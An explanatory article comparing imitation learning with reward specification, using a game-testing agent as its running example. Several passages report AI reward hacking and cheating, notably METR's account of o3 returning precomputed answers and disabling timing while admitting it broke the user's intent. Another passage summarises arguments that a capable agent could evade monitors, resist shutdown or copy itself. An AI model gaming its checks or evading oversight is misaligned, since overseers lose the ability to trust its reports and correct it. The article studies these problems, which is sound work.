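# Imitation Learning as an Alternative to Reward Specification, and the Fréchet Distance as a Measure of Imitation

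## Rewards, demonstrations and policies

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning are two ways of training an agent, a program that chooses one action after another to carry out a task. The agent may control a video game character, a robot or a car. In reinforcement learning, somebody writes a function that scores the agent's actions, and the agent learns by practice to score highly. In imitation learning, somebody performs the task, and the agent learns from a recording. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces the copying of recorded actions back to the late 1980s and to ALVINN, a system that learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.

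Game studios face the choice between rewards and demonstrations when they train agents to test levels. A designer who has moved a wall wants to know whether players can still finish the level. A trained agent could check this at once, whereas human testers may take days or weeks. *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2022) describes such an agent, developed at Electronic Arts and the University of Florence. In one of the paper's test levels, which serves here as a running example, the goal is behind a closed door that opens only after the agent goes to a button and presses it.

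### States, actions and trajectories

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment and an observation as a partial one. Most authors write "state" for whatever the agent receives, complete or not, and that looser usage is precise enough here. The Electronic Arts agent receives the direction and distance to the goal, along with a few facts about itself, such as whether it is climbing or can jump. It receives the same directions and distances for a list of objects the designer picks, which would include the button. It also receives a coarse three-dimensional grid of its surroundings, in which each cell holds a number for the type of object there.

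An action is something the agent can do at one step. The seven actions in this game are moving forward, moving backward, turning left, turning right, jumping, shooting and doing nothing. The agent can also use certain objects on the map.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, or it can assign a probability π(a|s) to each action a in state s. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ.

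A trajectory is the alternating sequence of states and actions that a policy passes through when run from the start of the level. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of someone, called the demonstrator, doing the task as it should be done. A rollout is a trajectory produced by running a trained policy. OpenAI uses "rollout" and "trajectory" as synonyms, but the narrower sense is useful for discussing how closely an agent's rollouts resemble someone's demonstrations.

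### What the designer has to supply

In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. An obvious candidate in the example is the negative of the distance to the goal, so the reward rises as the agent gets closer.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the details. Suppose the agent can walk straight to the closed door in 10 steps, at an average of 6 metres from the goal, and then stand there, 2 metres short. The trip by way of the button takes 30 steps at an average of 8 metres and ends on the goal itself, where the distance is zero. In an episode of 60 steps, standing at the door earns −60 − 100 = −160 in total, and pressing the button earns −240. The best policy under this reward never touches the button. At 100 steps the two come out equal, and in longer episodes the button wins. So the same scoring function asks for different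 behaviour depending on how long the level runs, which is probably not something the designer had in mind. (Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high reward in a way the designer did not want.)

Sestini and colleagues tried a reward of this kind, which grows as the agent nears the goal, and their agent usually got through the door. They also tried a hand-made reward that leads the agent through intermediate goals to the final one. In the example, that might mean one reward for reaching the button, another for passing the doorway and a last one at the goal. Whoever writes such a function must already know the route and be able to express it in code.

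Reinforcement learning turns the reward function into behaviour by trial and error. The policy starts out more or less random. The agent plays an episode, the program adds up the rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts θ so that actions from high-scoring episodes become more probable and actions from low-scoring ones less so. This goes on for thousands or millions of steps. The aim is the policy with the highest expected total reward,

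J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, and γ is a number, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. It has to hit on the button by chance before any reward can make pressing it more likely.

In imitation learning, the designer supplies recordings instead of a reward. The designer plays the level a few times while the game stores the state and the chosen action at every step. A script or a planning program can also provide the demonstrations. The designer does not have to state that the button matters. The recordings show this only in that every play-through goes to the button first.

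The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that imitation learning is useful in practice because demonstrating a task can be easier or safer than encoding it in a reward function or letting a robot experiment freely. It adds that reinforcement learning may be more effective when the robot can practise easily, as in a good simulator, and that imitation may not produce the desired performance when the demonstrator performs badly or inconsistently.

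Developers can also direct agents with scripts or written instructions. Studios have long scripted test bots by hand, which gives fine control but takes programming skill, and a script may stop working when the level changes. More recently, the agents in *PlayCraft* (2026), built on general-purpose models such as GPT-6, start from a brief written instruction, work out the rules from screenshots and improve over repeated attempts. A brief instruction is easier to supply than a reward function or a set of recordings, but it presumably specifies the route less precisely.

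### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to use the recordings is behavioural cloning, which treats them as an ordinary supervised learning problem. The program cuts the demonstrations into M separate pairs, each made up of a state s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. Training then looks for the parameters θ that maximise

(1/M) Σ log π(a|s),

the average, over all recorded pairs, of the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. In words: make the policy as unsurprised as possible by what the demonstrator did.

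Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the formula from the probability that the policy would have chosen the recorded actions. If the pairs are treated as independent, that probability is the product of all the π(a|s). A product of thousands of numbers below one is too small to compute with easily, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum without changing which policy maximizes it. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the usual substitute is the squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's.

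With seven actions, a uniform policy gives each a probability of 1/7, which has a natural logarithm of −1.95. If training raises the probability of the demonstrator's action to 0.9, the logarithm rises to −0.11. If the policy gives that action a probability of only 0.01, the logarithm is −4.61, so one confident disagreement lowers the total score more than forty good matches do together. If the demonstrator passes a pillar on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the policy with the best score gives each side a probability of one half. Behavioural cloning therefore copies how often the demonstrator takes each action, including habits and mistakes.

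The reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE, one of the earliest to adjust a policy directly, also works by changing log π(a|s). It does so for the agent's own actions and weights each by the total reward of its episode, as derived in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Behavioural cloning uses the demonstrator's actions and weights them all equally, and its objective has no term for the goal or the door. In a play-through of 300 steps, the button press is a single state-action pair, and giving it a probability of 0.01 lowers the average log-probability by only about 0.015. A policy that does this could match the designer almost everywhere and still fail to open the door.

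Behavioural cloning needs a record of actions as well as states, which used to limit the available data. *NitroGen* (2026) takes its action labels from public gameplay videos in which the player has overlaid a display of the controller inputs, and uses them for behavioural cloning across hundreds of games.

### DAgger

Behavioural cloning trains the policy only on states that the demonstrator visited. A small mistake can take the agent to states no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes. This problem is called compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

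1. The designer plays the level, and the program stores every state with the action taken in it.
2. Behavioural cloning on these pairs produces a first policy.
3. The agent plays the level under the current policy, and the program stores the states it reaches. Among them may be a corner beside the door where the designer never went.
4. For each of those states the designer gives the action that would have been right there.
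5. The program adds the new pairs to the old ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds, after which the designer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

Early policies can be so poor that their rollouts visit parts of the level that no later policy will reach. Ross and colleagues therefore let the demonstrator share control in step 3. At each moment, the game receives the demonstrator's action with probability β and the agent's own action otherwise, and β shrinks from round to round. They report that the simplest schedule often works best, with the demonstrator in full control in the first round and the agent in full control afterwards.

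Ross and colleagues' procedure requires a demonstrator who stays available and can say what to do in any state, however odd. In one of their tests, on the game Super Mario Bros., this demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internals. A person would find it harder to label hundreds of separate game states, because people tire and the program does not. In the version that Sestini and colleagues describe, the designer watches the agent, takes back the controller when the agent goes wrong and plays the level again. This is looser than the original procedure. The new recording covers the agent's mistakes only if the designer plays from the places where the agent got into trouble.

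### Two meanings of "imitation"

The term "imitation learning" covers two quite different procedures. One is the supervised copying just described, which trains the policy to match the demonstrator's recorded actions. The other is reinforcement learning with a reward that comes from the demonstrations. The agent still learns by trial and error, but its score depends either on how closely its behaviour resembles the recording or on a reward function that an algorithm infers from it.

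Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, complain that authors use "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstrations" interchangeably for methods with different assumptions. They reserve "learning from demonstrations" for reinforcement learning on a reward that measures similarity to recorded states, and they exclude behavioural cloning because it needs recorded actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis prefer a broad definition that includes both approaches. They distinguish methods for learning how an expert acts from methods for learning why, which try to recover the reward function that would explain the expert's choices.

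Supervised copying needs a record of the level designer's button presses, but plain behavioural cloning needs no practice in the game. Rewarding an agent for resembling the demonstration may need only a record of where the designer went, but it requires the long practice of reinforcement learning. The claim that "imitation is fast" may therefore be true of supervised copying but not of the reward-based method. From here on, "imitation" alone means supervised copying, by behavioural cloning or DAgger.

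### Where the views part

There are three positions on whether to use demonstrations or rewards. Sestini and colleagues argue that demonstrations are better for testing games because they give the designer more control over the agent's behaviour, make training faster, and remove the need to write a reward function. They grant that rewards are preferable when the designer wants an agent that explores and exploits the level. Those who favour rewards start from this concession. They argue that a reward specifies the goal and leaves the agent free to find a better way to reach it than the demonstrator's. Imitation is unlikely to produce such an improvement, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation methods do not generally aim to outperform the expert. The third position is to combine the two, for instance with one reward for the task and another that keeps the agent close to the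 demonstrated behaviour.

Control is the most contested point, partly because it can mean getting the agent to the goal or getting it there by the designer's own route. There is also disagreement about the resources required, which include hours of training, the number of demonstrations, and the time and skill of the people who supply them. Sestini and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to check whether their agent followed the demonstrated route. This is roughly the largest gap between two paths when they are matched as favourably as possible, and how much can be concluded from a small value is debatable. The disagreement about safety extends well beyond games. It concerns whether a very capable agent that copies people would stay within what people would do, when an equally capable agent that maximises a score might exploit any flaw in that score.

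## The case for training on demonstrations

Sestini and colleagues build their case around a level designer who knows the game well but has probably never trained a neural network. They argue that a testing tool for such a designer should meet six requirements:

- Imitation: the designer shows the agent what to do instead of programming it.
- Efficiency: training is close to instantaneous and needs few samples, meaning recorded or simulated steps.
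- Generalisation: the agent copes with reasonably small changes to the level without retraining.
- Controllability: the designer can have full control over the behaviour, which matters especially when checking short sequences.
- Personas: the agent can mimic the styles of different players.
- Expertise: the designer needs no knowledge of machine learning.

One of the list's six demands is imitation, which only a method that learns from demonstrations can satisfy, so the list favours the paper's own approach. A designer might want the other five from any tool.

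### Scripts, rewards and demonstrations

The paper compares imitation with scripted bots and with reinforcement learning. Its assessments come to roughly this:

| Requirement | Scripted bot | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | No | No | Yes |
| Efficiency | Depends on the complexity of the game | Slow, about two days in one earlier study | Minutes to a few hours |
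| Generalisation | Poor; a level change can make the script useless | Some | About the same as reinforcement learning |
| Controllability | Very fine | Low, unless an expert shapes the reward | High, through demonstrations and corrections |
| Personas | No assessment | Different rewards can produce different styles | Still an open problem |
| Expertise | Scripting skill and close knowledge of the level | Machine-learning knowledge, mainly for the reward | Little or none |

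Scripts give at least as much control as demonstrations, so control is an argument against reinforcement learning only.

Some of the entries are less favourable to imitation than they look. The two-day figure comes from a study in which agents had to explore a whole game scene thoroughly, which is a bigger task than following one route. Sestini and colleagues also object that adapting a game for reinforcement learning can require intrusive changes to its source code. But an imitation agent also has to read the game's state and send it actions, so it presumably avoids only part of that work.

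### The control argument

The argument that demonstrations give the designer more control has four premises:

1. A reward function scores what the agent does but leaves open how the agent earns the score.
2. Training for the highest score will use that freedom, whatever the designer had in mind.
3. A demonstration fixes the way of doing the task as well as the result.
4. When the agent still goes wrong, the designer can correct it by showing the right behaviour.

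If all four hold, a designer who cares how the agent reaches the goal should record demonstrations. Game testers often care about this. In the level with the closed door, an agent that reaches the goal by climbing over a badly placed wall has found a bug but has not tested the button.

A boat race is the standard example of a score that doesn't specify how the agent should earn it. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored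 on average 20 percent higher than human players.

A decade later, researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic found much the same with simulated bodies. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), they had language models write reward functions, trained policies on them, and scored the policies with each benchmark's own reward function. On the walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. Two of the researchers watched the recordings and judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training was to blame, the team also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so a policy could score well on these tasks without recognisably walking or crawling.

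In the same study, a simulated robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well, even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. A separate reward function, meant to represent human preferences, gave this policy a poor score. A defender of reward specification could fairly reply that the designer should have trained the robot with that function.

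The problem can persist even when an agent understands what people want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on programming and research tasks. In one task, the model was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. It wrote code that located the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step needed to measure the running time. METR then asked the model ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

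How often this happened depended heavily on the task. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks, but in every run on one task from another collection, where the model had access to the whole scoring function. Instructions made little difference on one optimisation task, where the model planned a hack in 16 of 20 attempts with the original prompt, 16 of 20 when asked not to cheat, and 19 of 20 when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. The model received no reward during these tests, so METR infers that it had learned to exploit scoring systems during training, where doing so was rewarded.

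Newer models still cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run in the same test setup. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

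These cases make it hard to deny that training can exploit a loose score, but saying that it always will is too strong. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they hack more often is mixed. A designer may well write an adequate reward, but it is difficult to know beforehand whether it is adequate.

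### What a demonstration fixes

OpenAI's account of the boat race proposed demonstrations as a remedy. The vast majority of people would try to finish the course, so an agent trained to copy them would too. METR's results lend this some support. The people who attempted its tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had used the kind of exploit it saw in models. People did have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did. If demonstrators rarely exploit the score, an agent trained on their recordings will have few exploits to copy.

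The AI safety textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* gives the same rationale, that the agent should reach the objective in the way the demonstrator intends. It calls this a presumption, which seems right, because a recording shows only what the demonstrator did in the states that came up, and the agent has to work out what to do in others. If the button is always to the left of the starting point in the recordings, a policy might learn to go left at the start rather than to look for the button.

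Supervised training has produced similar shortcuts elsewhere. Rogero describes models trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans, which learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Demonstrations can also carry the effects of a bad reward if the demonstrator was a model trained on one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its chatbots' habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI found many creature words in the example answers used for supervised training of a later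 model, GPT-5.5. A level designer who plays the demonstrations in person avoids this problem.

Perhaps the most attractive feature of demonstrations is how easily a designer can use them to correct an agent. Sestini and colleagues describe taking back the controller as no harder than playing the game again. With a reward function, the designer has to work out which part caused the unwanted behaviour, change it and train again, and the new version may have its own loophole. METR similarly warns that penalising a language model for the hacks a monitor detects can teach it to hack in ways the monitor misses.

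Sestini and colleagues accept that a reward with intermediate goals improves control, but they object to the time needed to design one, which takes expertise and many attempts.

### The speed argument

Demonstrations are supposed to save time in three ways:

1. The agent does not have to discover the right behaviour by exploring.
2. It therefore needs fewer samples.
3. Nobody has to go through rounds of reward tuning.

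An agent can need a huge number of attempts to find a reward by exploring. Suppose it gets a reward only when it reaches the button, which takes ten particular actions in a row. An untrained policy that picks evenly among seven actions would produce that sequence about once in 282 million attempts (7¹⁰). Real levels are easier, because many sequences lead to the button and a designer can reward partial progress. Still, one recording of the designer walking to the button provides a working sequence without any exploration.

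Each step of a recorded demonstration is also more informative than a step of trial and error, because it includes the right action. A reward often comes long after the action that mattered, so the training algorithm has to compare many episodes to find out which actions helped.

Tuning a reward multiplies training time, because the designer usually learns what is wrong with a reward by training an agent on it. If one training run takes two days, five versions of the reward take ten. This kind of tuning seems to be normal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examines published work on self-driving cars and reports how the rewards for eight publications were designed. In all eight cases, the researchers said they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily.

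Game testing adds a further difficulty because levels change all the time. According to *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025), developers who use reinforcement learning have to repeat the whole process after every important change to a level. The paper describes imitation as more direct and less expensive when demonstrations are available, though somebody has to spend time recording them.

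The argument about tuning has become weaker since Sestini and colleagues wrote. Language models can now propose reward functions and revise them based on the results, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that their rewards typically far surpass those that people write. This saves the designer work, but it still requires computation to test the rewards. In one example, a method called Eureka generated eight rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button, and trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. Eureka then revised the best reward for another round. In that time, the designer of the level with the door could have recorded several play-throughs.

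### Christiano's reason for thinking imitation safer

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, has made a short safety case for imitation. In RLHF, the reward reflects people's judgements of the model's output. Christiano argues that a model trained this way may find very creative ways to get reward, some of them harmful, whereas an imitator will not deliberately do what the demonstrator would not do. The word "deliberately" matters because an imitator can still make mistakes that the demonstrator would never make.

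He had described the same advantage in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, where he calls it "exceptionally simple, robust, and easy to understand". But the essay rejects simple copying, because a copy is rarely perfect. For example, a person might stack blocks in 3 seconds and succeed 95% of the time, while a robot needs 10 seconds to stack them but can knock them over exactly as the person does. The robot matches the person in 5% of trials if it always knocks the blocks over and in none if it stacks them slowly and successfully, so always failing makes it the best imitator by this measure.

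In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano calls it "probably false" that RLHF is less safe than imitation for equally useful models, though he is uncertain and suspects that the differences are small. The short reason he gives is still a good statement of why people find imitation reassuring, including those who hope it would keep a very capable AI from causing a catastrophe.

### Where rewards are preferable

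Sestini and colleagues prefer rewards for exploration. In one of their tests, for example, a reward-trained agent found a different way to the goal. They consider this a drawback when testing the intended route, but add that it would be very useful for detecting exploits. They also acknowledge that earlier work on personas relied on different reward functions, and that producing several playing styles by imitation alone remains difficult.

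The concession about exploration is a large one. When they asked 16 professional designers to rate nine qualities of a testing agent from 1 to 7, exploration averaged highest, at 6.81. Exact imitation of the demonstrations averaged 4.56, just above controllability, which came last at 4.18. The sample is small, and the designers disagreed much more about control than about exploration. But they seem to have wanted an agent that finds problems they had not thought of, and a faithful copy of their own play is poorly suited to that.

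## The case for specifying a reward

An agent that explores in search of reward may find a better route to the goal than the demonstrator's. Suppose that in the level with the closed door, the designer gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.01 for every step. The designer's own route via the button takes 30 steps and earns 0.70. A route that cuts a corner and takes 22 steps earns 0.78, so reinforcement learning will favour it once the agent has found it. Behavioural cloning gives a policy that cuts the corner a lower score, even though it does the task better, because it assigns less probability to the designer's recorded actions.

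### Judging a result without knowing the way

Defenders of rewards also claim that a reward generalises further than behaviour. A beginner at chess can recognise checkmate and award the winner a point without considering any of the winner's moves, and this rule applies to every possible game. Recordings of the beginner's own games are a poor guide to how to play, and they cover only positions like the ones the beginner reached. Likewise, people can recognise that a traveller has arrived safely or that a patient has recovered from malaria, even if they could not have planned the journey or the treatment.

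AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the results of games against itself, illustrates this. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the reinforcement learning pioneer tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he admires how AlphaZero gives up pieces for a positional advantage and waits a long time for the benefit. Someone scoring its moves one by one might have marked many of them as mistakes.

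One objection is that normal behaviour may extend to new situations about as well as a reward does. A good imitator might cope well in a new level with the same kinds of doors and buttons. The advantage of a reward should appear when the goal is familiar but the way to reach it is not. This advantage also depends on the reward describing the goal accurately. The rules of chess define winning exactly, but distance to the goal is only a proxy for solving the level, and it can favour an agent that waits at the closed door.

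Sutton goes further in the interview and argues that imitation provides no standard for calling an action right or wrong. A language model trained to continue human text learns what a person would say next, but its training does not define what it should say. With a reward, the right action is the one that brings more reward, so the agent can test anything people have taught it and discard what fails. Patel objects that imitation at least gives a model sensible first guesses, which it can then improve through experience. Sutton replies that a first guess must be a guess at the right action, which imitation does not define.

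### The ceiling on human data

The broadest statement of the case comes from Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. The two accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think that imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman ability across many important tasks. They give several reasons:

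- AI developers have used up most of the data good enough to improve a strong agent, or soon will.
- New theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people now understand, so no recording contains them.
- Human data includes human errors. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed experiments to find out otherwise.
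- Any fixed method of generating artificial data will fall behind as the agent improves, whereas an agent's own experience becomes more advanced along with the agent.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system can learn from the computer check whether a proof is valid, even if no mathematician would have written it.

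A policy trained by imitation can do better than its demonstrator, so "ceiling" is a slightly loose word for the limit on imitation. If a demonstrator takes the correct turn 80% of the time, a policy that always picks the demonstrator's most probable action will take it every time. Imitation can remove occasional slips in this way, but it provides no way to identify when a rare or unrecorded action would have been better.

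The classic comparison between imitation and reward comes from Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a similar player on human games. That player predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within 24 hours of starting to train.

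Go is close to an ideal task for rewards, because the rules determine who has won and a program can play millions of games without causing damage. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the methods behind these successes did not carry over from simulations to open-ended problems, where the goals are harder to define.

### Where the reward comes from

Silver and Sutton propose using grounded rewards, which come from measurable events in the world. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. A system searching for stronger materials could use measured tensile strength. They contrast this with asking an expert to approve an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An expert judging only a recipe can reject a good cake, while someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was tasty. In their view, rewards based on experts' advance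 judgements also limit how well an agent can perform, because it cannot discover a strategy that the experts undervalue.

A single measurement is rarely what the user wants, so they suggest a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and put out one number as the reward. In a simple version,

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the x's are measurements such as hours of sleep or steps walked, and the w's are their weights. Training then happens at two levels. The agent learns to maximise r, while a second process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied with the results. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could in this way direct a large amount of independent learning.

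Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement. But he objects that the proposal does not specify which reward would make such an agent safe, and that every candidate in it would reward dangerous behaviour if the agent were capable enough.

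If a fitness agent's reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can score highly by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward counts the user's actual exercise, the agent can force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. An agent that maximises Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Including the user's approval in the reward gives the agent a reason to pressure or manipulate the user into approving.

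Byrnes argues that the second level of training does not remove the problem. Suppose the reward combines a hundred measurements and the system can choose any weights for them. If every combination in this "100-dimensional snake pit", as he calls it, leads a very capable agent to do something terrible, a clever method of choosing among them does not help.

Silver and Sutton partly answer this in their essay by arguing that people could correct a bad reward step by step, as they do when they notice somebody gaming a target. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would receive a different reward once people showed concern, long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which might slow a dangerous system down, but concede that none of this guarantees a perfect match with what people want.

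Byrnes accepts that this kind of correction works today. A developer trains an agent, sees it do something unwanted, switches it off, edits the reward and tries again. He expects the method to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off as another obstacle, because the agent could then hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

A possible answer is that agents start out weak, so their early attempts to pressure users would be clumsy and bring negative feedback. An agent might then learn to avoid such behaviour before it could succeed at it. But it might also learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes points out that many agents choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Negative feedback comes too late if the agent has already copied itself elsewhere or rewritten its own reward.

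For a game-testing agent this danger is remote. It acts only inside the game, and the designer can always retrain it, so a badly chosen reward does little harm beyond wasting time. For very capable agents, Byrnes has the stronger argument, because the essay offers a way to adjust rewards but no particular reward that there is good reason to trust. Byrnes thinks a safe one probably exists, though nobody has found it. When Patel asked what the reward of a general agent would be, Sutton called the reward function "arbitrary" and gave the examples of winning for a chess player and perhaps nuts for a squirrel. He suggested adding a reward for understanding the environment better, but whoever builds the agent would still have to choose the main reward.

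### Robots and language models

Robot experiments test the argument under less ideal conditions than Go. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object into a container. Both used OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. For imitation, a motion-planning program supplied up to 64,000 demonstrations, but performance stopped improving at roughly 16,000. For reinforcement learning, the reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it.

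In the training conditions, the reward-trained robot did about as well as the best imitator. On unseen objects and tables, it did 42.6% better. Its advantage was largest when the researchers changed the starting positions or moved the object partway through the task. With one unfamiliar object, the imitator kept trying to grasp something it was already holding, while the reward-trained robot lifted it and finished. Neither method had an advantage when only the appearance of the scene changed.

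The reward-trained robot had practised recovering from failed grasps, which probably never occurred in the demonstrations. The study therefore compares reinforcement learning with behavioural cloning of successful runs. DAgger might have narrowed the gap, since the motion planner could have supplied the right action in states the imitator reached by mistake. Liu and colleagues also note that they tested only one kind of task and no physical robots.

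Researchers have made similar comparisons with language models. Here the imitation method is supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on example answers. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. It trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, and the test made them worth 11, 12 and 13. In navigation, it trained with compass directions and the test required "left" and "right" instead. These were the scores under the changed rules, in per cent:

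| Task | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The card-game scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are the share of correct steps. Reinforcement learning helped only modestly in the card game. The sharp drop in the imitation-trained models' scores is more striking, especially in navigation, where the model had presumably learned to answer with compass directions regardless of the instructions. Later work on other tasks often reaches similar conclusions. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), for instance, reports that reinforcement learning consistently beat supervised fine-tuning in legal translation.

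But imitation can also generalise, so it is too simple to say that imitation memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved greatly at mathematics but little or not at all at other tasks, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on a graduate-level science test. When the long reasoning was cut from the solutions, the same training raised these scores only to 40.3% and 48.3%.

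So some earlier studies may have stopped training too soon, or used demonstrations that showed too little of the reasoning behind the answer. Weaker models copied the length of the solutions but gained little from them. The training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

These demonstrations differ from recordings of a person because another language model wrote them and the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers. That filter acts partly as a reward, since it selects demonstrations by their results. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) similarly notes that supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can match or beat reinforcement learning in some cases. A studio with a good agent could train a second one on its rollouts, but someone would first have to produce the good agent.

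### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

Developers of advanced language models generally use both imitation and reward. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it written by people. They then use supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as closely related to behavioural cloning. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human preferences or automatic checks of the model's solutions.

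The usual view is that the first stage supplies broad knowledge and the second teaches the model to respond in a useful form. Reinforcement learning then leads the model to use successful methods more often. Without the earlier stages, the model might succeed too rarely to learn much from its rewards. Chu and colleagues found that their model needed supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could help, because without it the model didn't follow the required output format.

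Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes. In 2025, Byrnes attributed language models' abilities overwhelmingly to the first stage, but thought reinforcement learning's share was growing.

In robotics, the contributions are easier to separate. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained physical robots on eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and making orange juice. People demonstrated the tasks by remote control, which tends to produce slow, cautious movements. For most tasks, a person pressed a key to give a reward when the robot succeeded, and small penalties discouraged slow or jerky motion. The better of two imitation methods succeeded 67.8% of the time on average. Reinforcement learning on recorded rollouts raised the average to 91.8%, and after a final period of live practice, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 test runs.

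Lei and colleagues describe imitation as limited by the demonstrator's skill, but the success rates are weak evidence for this because the demonstrators could presumably do the tasks, so most of the imitators' failures were probably failures to copy them. Speed is a better test, and the finished robots were as fast as or faster than expert human operators on several tasks.

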